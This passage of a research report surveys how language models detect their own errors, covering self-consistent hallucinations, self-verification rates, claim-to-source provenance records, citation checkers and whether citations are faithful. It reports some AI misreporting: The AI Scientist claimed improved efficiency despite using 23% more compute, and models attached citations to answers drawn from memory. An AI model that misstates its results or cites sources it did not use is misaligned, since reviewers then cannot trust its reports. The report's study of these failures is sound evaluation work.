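Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder those errors are to catch. They drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested the four signals on each type separately, with four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

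| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy often does worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. This is almost true by definition, because these errors have near-zero entropy while some correct answers vary a little. The activation probe does much better, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the error even when the model keeps giving the same answer.

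Comparing several sampled answers to the same question can miss errors, because a model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are unsure, so that sampling can expose the uncertainty.

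Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, but self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for newer models, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. The method in the last row of the table takes advantage of this by giving the answer to another model and reading that model's activations as well. This counts as external feedback, not self-checking, because the other model's knowledge is new information.

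### How many of its errors did Gemma flag?

Kumaran and colleagues compared most of these signals on one task. Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 questions, always choosing the most likely tokens, and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". In a separate step, they showed it each question with its own reply, labelled "Your answer", and had it output Y or N to indicate whether the reply was correct. It had no documents, tools or space to reason.

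It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It then confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also endorsed 68% of its wrong ones. In this report's terms, recall was 32% and the false alarm rate was 2%. (The paper uses "false alarm" for the opposite case, an endorsed error.) For 1,000 answers, those rates give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 78 | 167 | 245 |
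| Right answers | 15 | 740 | 755 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

About 84% of the flagged answers are wrong, so a flag is worth acting on. The absence of a flag is much less informative, because about 18% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers before the check.

An unflagged answer is also less likely to be correct when the questions are harder. If Gemma had answered only 40% correctly, with the same recall and false alarm rate, 408 of 800 unflagged answers (51%) would have been wrong.

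Part of the problem is that the model leans strongly towards Y. A stricter threshold, which flags an answer whenever the model only weakly prefers Y to N, might help. Kumaran and colleagues measure how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones and how strongly they lean towards Y. If the standard statistical model behind these two measures holds, removing the lean would raise recall to about 80% and the false alarm rate to about 20%. Of 1,000 answers, the check would then flag roughly 195 wrong ones and 150 right ones. That might suit a medical review in which someone rechecks every flagged answer, but the false alarms would be tiresome in a chatbot.

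Kumaran and colleagues then tested what predicts whether Gemma will flag an error. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), stated confidence did fairly well (0.74), and a probe on the model's activations did best (0.96). The probe read the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely set before it was asked to check, and its stated confidence conveyed only part of the information behind that verdict.

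This result is of limited use because the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is wrong for 68% of the errors. Even a perfect predictor of the verdict would miss the same errors as Gemma. To catch more of them, a probe would have to be trained on whether the answers are right, as Tan and colleagues' probes were. Stated confidence predicted actual correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities with one of 0.76.

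An intervention on 1,000 questions supports the idea that Gemma uses the signal at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the representation of the answer, after which Gemma could hardly distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, at one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the lost ability. But deleting that activation when everything else was left intact had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

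The main findings held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for a task of judging how two sentences relate. The probe also partly predicted which self-corrected answers would be right, though only weakly for Gemma's own trivia errors (AUROC 0.61).

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. GPT-4o wrote false answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt presented them as "the candidate's answer". The published statistics imply that Gemma accepted about 31% of the plausible ones and about 1% of those from an unrelated subject. This doesn't prove that Gemma favors its own answers, because its errors are by definition answers it rated more likely than the correct ones, and there is no reason to expect it to rate GPT-4o's false answers that way.

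### Does the model go easy on its own errors?

A model might accept its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, which more knowledge would fix. It might also be less critical of text labeled as its own, which changing the label might fix.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the pattern in natural errors. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. But a model that misreads an image once may misread it again, so the result fits both explanations.

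To separate them, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the model does worse when the error appears to be its own:

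blind spot = 1 − *P*(right final answer | own error) / *P*(right final answer | user's error)

On the simplest problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of the identical errors in its own reply. This relative drop of 57% is its blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so they reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error seemed to be their own.

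The models had the knowledge to correct the error, since they could correct the same one when a user made it. Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly contain polished answers without corrections. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

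In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning as if the model had made the error, then asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the same statement as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly said the statement was wrong.

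Relabeling the error raised the success rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, flagged 17% of the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning but 70% of the same errors when they appeared as memory entries. Repeating the error inside the model's reasoning barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from drawing attention to the error. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes didn't help much either.

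Flagging more errors did not lead to more correct answers. Chen and colleagues checked two models' final answers on arithmetic problems and found no significant change in any of the eight comparisons. With the memory label, Qwen's accuracy went from 77% to 80%. Llama 3.3 70B went from flagging no errors to flagging 87% of them, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 57%. With only 30 problems per condition, that drop could be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a real change of moderate size.

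The explanation seems to be that both models often ignored the false statement and worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. An explicit flag is still useful because it shows a reader which step to distrust. But the main experiment relabeled only false statements, so it gives no false alarm rate, and a model that rejected every memory entry would have scored perfectly. With different instructions, the label can also make a model more likely to accept a false statement. When the prompt said to treat the memory entry as true without verifying it, Qwen adopted the false statement in 70% of runs, up from 3%.

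### Inserted errors and natural ones

There is good reason to doubt that these large effects would carry over to errors that models make themselves. An experimenter who inserts "1 + 1 = 3" has chosen a mistake that the model can easily detect. Natural errors are more likely to come from a falsehood that the model treats as true, or from a gap in its knowledge, which changing the label can't fill.

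Tsui tested this by taking errors that three small models had actually made, between 76 and 274 per test, and presenting them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui notes that this is a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, but it is still far below the success rates on inserted errors. Chen and colleagues also used a selected set of problems, keeping only those on which the model had failed to correct the inserted error without prompting.

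Relabeling may expose a larger share of natural errors in stronger models, which have more knowledge to draw on. For now, the 64.5% figure is best read as evidence that labels matter, and the results for Gemma are a better guide to how many factual errors a similar model will miss.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do much better on inserted errors. Tsui found their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered more often when the error was in their own reply. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of inserted arithmetic errors without relabeling, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them in a small check. Qwen3 30B flagged 53% without relabeling and 83% when the error appeared as a memory entry.

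These models may have fewer mistakes left to find when asked to check a finished answer, because they have already corrected some along the way and the rest are ones their own checking missed. No published test appears to give recall and false alarm rates for the newest of them, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, when they check factual answers without tools.

The closest recent evidence comes from agents that do have tools. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands. The researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the official test on it. They then compared the result with the agent's own check.

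The agents almost always checked their work. On average they detected 61% of the wrong solutions, about twice Gemma's recall, and 93% of their error reports were correct. But only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were right, partly because the tasks were hard. Judging from Luo and colleagues' averages, only about three in ten first solutions were correct.

The comparison with Gemma is loose, because the tasks and models differ and language models classified the agents' checks. The agents could also get external feedback by running a program and seeing whether it failed, which a model rereading its own literature review cannot do. Even so, they missed nearly four in ten of their errors.

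## How is a conclusion traced to its sources and checked against them?

A model's confidence and internal activity reveal only some of its errors. If an answer cites documents, anyone can also check it against them, as long as the system has recorded which passages each claim rests on and how the model combined them. To build that record, software splits the answer into claims, restores the context each claim lost in the split, attaches the exact passages, and labels the link between each passage and its claim. When a claim rests on several passages, the software also writes down the inference drawn from them. The record shows whether the evidence justifies the claim, but not necessarily how the model reached it.

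### Splitting an answer and restoring context

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method that processes each sentence of an answer in three stages. A language model first removes anything that nobody could verify, such as an opinion. It then looks for ambiguity, since a sentence like "They will update the policy next year" can't be checked unless the surrounding text establishes who will update which policy, and when. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. Otherwise the model splits the sentence into claims and adds missing context in brackets, so that readers know it inferred those words. In the drug example, "It lowered blood pressure" would become "[The drug] lowered blood pressure [in an eight-week trial]".

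Readers cannot easily judge how much context a claim needs. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, John Smith argued for government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a checker might find him opposing regulation in another field and reject the claim, although the original sentence was accurate. To measure whether missing context changed the outcome, they had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. Software then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts.

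In a test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from their source sentences, but the claims covered only 88% of the verifiable details. With Google as the search engine, adding context to claims changed the verdict on about 11% of them. For another 8%, the claim passed both with and without the added context, but the evidence found for the version without it didn't support the version with it.

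Human readers have found fewer problems of this kind. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One misstated the answer it came from, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. The comparison is loose because the answers and methods differ, but readers probably miss some important omissions.

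Splitting can also delete the inference that most needs checking, such as the "therefore" in the earlier drug example. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to identify the relationships within a sentence before splitting it. The "therefore" can then have its own entry in the record.

### The drug example as a record

The next step is to attach passages to each claim and label how each passage relates to it. A passage supports a claim if it entails the claim, contradicts it if it entails that the claim is false, and is labeled "silent" if it does neither. The table applies these labels to the drug answer.

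| Part of the answer | Wording | Source A (eight-week trial) | Source B (study of blood pressure and strokes) | A and B together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial. | Supports | Silent | Support | Pass |
| Premise | People with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes. | Silent | Supports | Support | Pass |
| Joining step | If both premises are true, the drug prevents strokes. | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fail: an association need not be causal, and eight weeks is too short |
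| Conclusion | The drug prevents strokes. | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fail |

The sources support both premises, but the conclusion about strokes fails because no passage entails it and it doesn't follow from the premises. Neither source contradicts it, so the system should label it unsupported and look for a trial that counted strokes before anyone calls it false.

The joining step needs its own row so that a reviewer can dispute it directly. Without that row, the record would show a conclusion with two real citations, and the reviewer would have to reconstruct the argument.

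### How checkers score a passage and a claim

An entailment checker is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely the passage is to support the claim, contradict it, or be silent on it. For source B and the stroke claim, it might return 0.25 for "supports", 0.05 for "contradicts" and 0.70 for "silent". Software that accepts a claim only when "supports" exceeds 0.5 would reject this one.

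A model judge is a general language model that is given the same material and instructed to return a verdict. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge received the question, one claim and its quotations, and labeled the claim fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. The system ran the judge three times and took the majority verdict. Judges can be much more accurate than older classifiers. When Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims by hand, GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on 5, while those of a classifier from 2020 differed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup.

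The most recent comparison is in *GauntletScore* (2026), by Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the checker they tested. The checker combines three models, called readers. The first two are "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of text. The third is a general-purpose frontier model, which the system consults unless the first two both confidently find the claim supported. The software starts at even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies those odds by a factor for each reading. For example, two independent readings that each triple the odds would raise them to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it.

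The test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with documents and human labels. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
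| First reader alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Second reader alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Third reader alone (sample of 2,992 claims) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

GauntletScore is effectively tied with the best system on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, at 79.45%. On the sample, it was statistically tied with its own third reader. Combining readers therefore added little accuracy over the best single reader, but it did store a reading for every verdict.

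These rates are averages over very different material. On ExpertQA, a set of expert-curated questions, GauntletScore reached 60%, and the leading published systems scored 59% to 61%. That is close to guessing, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to check specialist reports.

The value of a flag also depends on how many claims are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson quote an October 2026 leaderboard that tests models on summarizing a supplied document, where the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with GauntletScore's average rates would flag 77 of them and 163 supported claims, so two flags in three would be false alarms. If 400 were unsupported, which is realistic for cited web reports, it would flag 309 of them and 109 supported claims. About three flags in four would then be right,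 but the checker would miss 91 unsupported claims.

Splitting a summary into sentences affects this balance. On news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while its first reader caught 21. Several of the extra catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness led the system to accept 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for the first reader. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail.

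Judges do no better on web citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on a deliberately hard set in which only 18.4% of the cited sources supported their claims. The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that are right with the share of right citations that are accepted. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A judge that scored 0.75 and wrongly accepted as many citations as it wrongly rejected would be wrong about a quarter of those it accepted. Some judges scored much higher, up to 0.91, at recognising whether a source was relevant.

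Requiring a model and a fixed rule to agree can reduce wrong approvals. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 claims that had no traceable source, while a strict rule-based checker accepted 7 of them. When both accepted a claim, they were right for 51 of 52 claims. But the strict checker accepted only about a third of the traceable claims, so the rest would still need another check.

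### Why one passage at a time isn't enough

Many checkers compare a claim with each passage separately and accept it if any passage supports it. This rejects valid conclusions that need two premises. In the earlier diuretic example, neither source A (the drug is a diuretic) nor source B (diuretics increase urine output) entails the conclusion *c* alone. Both comparisons fail, although

{A, B} ⊨ *c*, where *A* ⊭ *c* and *B* ⊭ *c*.

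The obvious remedy is to give the checker all the cited passages at once. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) counts a sentence as supported when the quotations attached to it, taken together, entail it. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related rule to find irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant only if it can't support the statement alone and removing it doesn't change the support from the others. In the diuretic example, removing either source leaves the statement unsupported, so both citations count as relevant.

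Checking each part of a conclusion separately can also fail to catch an invalid conclusion. Splitting it up may drop the step that connects the parts, or the checker may stop at the first supporting passage before reaching one that contradicts the claim.

A joint check solves the first problem only if the checker can recognise a bad inference. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of models accepting bad inferences. In one of the examples, a model concluded that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do and that a spider is an animal. A checker might accept the stroke claim just as easily, since the two findings it joins sound related.

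No current accuracy figure shows how often this happens. LLM-AggreFact supplies the text for each claim, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off their system's functions for weighing several sources and checking causal claims. Their 79.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the system would detect a synthesis error like the stroke claim.

### What the record can contain

Systems differ in what they store as evidence, and therefore in what software can check without another model's judgment.

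| Form of record | What the system stores | What software can check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | Words copied from the source | Whether the words appear there |
| Character-level citation | The start and end positions of a passage | Whether the positions exist |
| Reference to a table cell | The name of the cell that holds a value | Whether the cell exists, and its value |
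| Minimal provenance | A small set of sentences sufficient to reproduce the answer | Whether the same model still gives that answer |
| Belief graph | Statements that a model accepts, and rules joining them | Whether the statements obey the rules |
| Claim–evidence graph | Claims, sources, inferences and labeled links | Whether each claim has a complete path to a source |

**Quotations and character positions.** *Verifiable by Construction* asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence a judge found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

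| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported after a search of what the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but its quotations often covered only part of a claim. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation and attached a quotation that gave the dose but not the week. Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines, so the claims were usually supported even though the quotations were incomplete. Prompting models to make their quotations cover every point improved most of the scores. A model gave the verdicts, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases (Cohen's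 kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A character-level citation avoids misquotation by storing a passage's position in the document, so that software can copy the text directly instead of relying on the model to retype it. This would help a model like Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed the verbatim test on 31% of its citations, but not Claude Opus 5, which needs to select more evidence. The stored positions stop working if someone edits the document, so the system must keep the version that the model read.

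Answers made mostly of quotations are easy to check but less useful. Worledge and colleagues had people rate seven systems, ranging from one that listed excerpts to one that synthesized freely. With more synthesis, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50% and checking took up to three times as long. No single source sentence states a new conclusion, so the reader needs a record of the inference as well as the citations.

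**References to table cells.** *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method for answers based on tables. When the model describes a basketball game, it writes a field name such as `visitor.city` instead of the value, and a separate program looks up the field and inserts "Portland". The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of two quarter scores, and SymGen records which cells the calculation used.

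Because the program copies each value, the model can't mistype it. The model can still choose the wrong cell, but in a check of 20 game summaries per model, more than 99.5% of the references were right for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Searching the table afterwards for matching values identified the right cell only 35% to 46% of the time, since several cells can hold the same number. Readers checked SymGen's summaries about 20% faster but didn't find more errors.

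MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* notes that SymGen needs structured data, such as a table, and that a reader may not notice a reference to the wrong cell. The words around a value can also be wrong. If the drug trial's table listed an average fall of 8 points, SymGen could insert the 8 correctly into a sentence with an unsupported claim that the drug prevents strokes.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tests which passages are enough to reproduce a model's answer, rather than asking the model which passages it used. A set of sentences from the source text is verifiable provenance if the model, given only those sentences and the same question, gives an answer that means the same as its answer from the full text. The provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

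When they asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, those sentences reproduced it in only 53% to 74% of cases on average, so a test is necessary. Testing every selection is impractical because *n* sentences have 2ⁿ subsets. Removing one sentence at a time took over two hours per document on one dataset and cost more than 100 times as much as the original answer. Their system, BLIP, first narrows the text to a small selection that still reproduces the answer, then trims it until it is minimal. This costs about as much as asking the original question.

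Sentences can reproduce an answer without supporting it. A model that concluded from two studies that the drug prevents strokes would probably reach the same conclusion from their two key sentences, and BLIP would return those sentences as provenance. BLIP can also leave out a premise that the model already knows. In the diuretic example, a model might answer correctly without the sentence establishing that diuretics increase urine output, so BLIP could drop that sentence even though a reader may need it.

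Kassner and colleagues' system, REFLEX, builds a **belief graph** that records statements a model accepts and the rules by which some follow from others. It starts from each possible answer and asks the model for premises that would entail it, then for premises that would entail those. The model also gives its confidence in every statement and rule. To remove contradictions, a solver then looks for the beliefs to reject and rules to break whose combined confidence is lowest.

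Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of two premises, that mammals give live birth and that giraffes are mammals, and 0.8 to the inference that giraffes therefore give live birth. It also assigns 0.3 to the claim that giraffes do not give live birth. The solver reverses this claim, because doing so overrides a confidence of only 0.3, while dropping a premise would override 0.9 and rejecting the inference would override 0.8.

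On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised the share of applicable rules that the model's beliefs obeyed from 86–88% to 96–97%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, 74.0% to 75.0% and 80.2% to 80.0%. Consistent beliefs can still be false, and these came from the model, with no documents to check them against. The useful part for a literature review is the format, in which a rule can require several premises together and a reviewer can reject the rule while keeping its premises.

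**Claim–evidence graphs.** A claim–evidence graph applies a similar structure to outside evidence. *VeriGraph* (2026) does this for data analysis. In a report on card payments, the claim that 7.79% of transactions led to fraudulent disputes links to the calculation that produced the figure, so a reviewer can rerun it without searching through the agent's log. *VeriGraph* records the final report as an inference from a selected set of such claims. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that keeps links to papers and passages in a graph, which it also uses to review literature, propose ideas and plan experiments. A reviewer can check a figure by rerunning its calculation, but someone still has to judge whether a linked passage entails a scientific conclusion.

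### Four proposed measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for judging such a record. They call an answer auditable if independent reviewers can verify it with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the answer, its graph and the cited sources. The graph has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each reasoning step is labeled as deduction, induction or synthesis, and the links between nodes include "supports" and "contradicts". Each "supports" link also has an entailment score from 0 to 1.

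Four measures are computed from this graph and from tests with human reviewers. For example, suppose the drug answer contains the two premises, the stroke claim citing both sources, and a fourth, uncited claim that the drug has no side effects.

**Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source:

*PCov* = claims with complete paths / all claims

The first three of the four claims have paths, so coverage is 0.75. The stroke claim counts as covered because the record shows where it came from, even though the inference is bad.

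**Provenance soundness** is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim, with an entailment score above a chosen threshold:

*PSnd* = pairs that pass / all cited pairs

The answer has four pairs, one for each premise and two for the stroke claim. Only the premises pass, so soundness is 2/4, or 0.5. Like any check that takes one passage at a time, this measure would fail the valid diuretic conclusion, scoring it 0 out of 2, the same as the invalid stroke claim. Scoring each claim against all its sources together would fix this.

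**Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports:

*CTran* = conflicts reported / conflicts present

Suppose the search also finds a trial in which the drug didn't lower blood pressure and a study in which lower blood pressure wasn't linked to fewer strokes. If the answer mentions only the trial, it discloses one of the two conflicts, so its transparency is 0.5. Someone must know about both conflicts to calculate this, and the measure is undefined when there are no conflicts.

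**Audit effort** is the average time that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources:

*AEff* = total checking time / number of claims checked

If three claims take 2, 3 and 10 minutes to check, audit effort is the average, 5 minutes per claim. Rasheed and colleagues suggest automatically counting the sources and steps in a claim's path instead. That would take little effort, but one doubtful causal step can take longer to assess than ten simple lookups.

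These proposed measures have barely been tested. Rasheed and colleagues apply three of them to one illustrative example, about whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate, with four sources and three claims. A version without recorded reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while a version with a full graph scores 1 on all three. It is unclear how they calculated the 0.25. In the figure's caption they describe it as one valid pair out of four, but in the text they describe it as one claim out of four with a complete path, although there are only three claims. They report no audit times, so their central claim that a graph makes checking much faster remains untested.

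### When the reviewer has the same evidence as the writer

Rasheed and colleagues object that reviewer models that share the writer's evidence check only internal consistency. Their objection applies to a case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. One experiment was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. It raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and The AI Scientist still reported improved efficiency in its paper. A reviewer that checked the paper only against its chosen measure, accuracy, would have found nothing wrong.

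A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on what it shares with the writer. If it receives only the writer's notes, it can't detect an error in them. If it also receives the original passages, it can check whether they support each claim, so it could reject the stroke claim. In CaLM, Hsu and colleagues have a second, smaller model answer the question from the cited documents alone, without seeing the first model's answer. If the two answers differ too much, the first model keeps the parts they share and tries again with more documents. This improved results on three sets of questions by 1.5% to 7% on average.

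But two models can make the same bad inference from the same documents, and neither can determine from A and B whether a faulty monitor produced the blood pressure readings. To find a five-year stroke trial that the first search missed, the reviewer has to run its own search.

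## Does a model's explanation show how it reached its answer?

A cited source can justify a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a retrieved document containing that fact. The document justifies the answer, but the model may have learned the capital in training and then attached a document that matched. The text would be identical either way, so nobody can tell from reading it where the answer came from.

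Earlier studies had used "correctness" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, so Wallat and colleagues defined them separately. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching source is post-rationalizing. Quotations, entailment scores and claim–evidence graphs can show that a citation is correct, but not that it is faithful.

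### Moving the citation

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to another passage shouldn't change the citation unless the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support an answer on its own, so a model that now cites the altered passage is probably just matching words.

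When the phrase went into a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in its answer. The rate was 57% for passages it had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" therefore measures how often a model cites a passage because a phrase was pasted into it, under the condition most likely to produce such citations. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also doesn't establish that the answers came from memory, because a model could take its answer from the right passage both times and still cite the wrong one.

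In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control without the pasted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

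The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model had cited all of these before the pasting and cited 79% to 90% of them afterward, so the high rate alone does not show that the pasting had an effect. The rate was 11% to 20% when counting only citations attached to the relevant sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages may have some reason to cite a passage once it contains the pasted words.

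They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, so the result may not hold in normal use.

### Changing the evidence

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the new value and had relied on memory if it repeated the old one. One model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave 1866.

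The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used its sources.

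These rates depend heavily on the edit. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller edits are probably more informative. In an early version of the test, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

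Even the corrected test may miss some answers that came from memory, because editing the passages creates a conflict with memory that did not exist when the model first answered. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. It may still have relied on memory for some of those 191 when the original passages matched what it remembered.

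Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its answers from memory. That is a good reason to expect entailment checks to miss unfaithful citations in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result. The edited passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so an accurate checker should have caught them. The experiment mainly shows that the checkers overlook wrong dates.

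van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other to find which of them controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers, so answering and citing seem to be partly separate processes.

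### Testing a chain of thought

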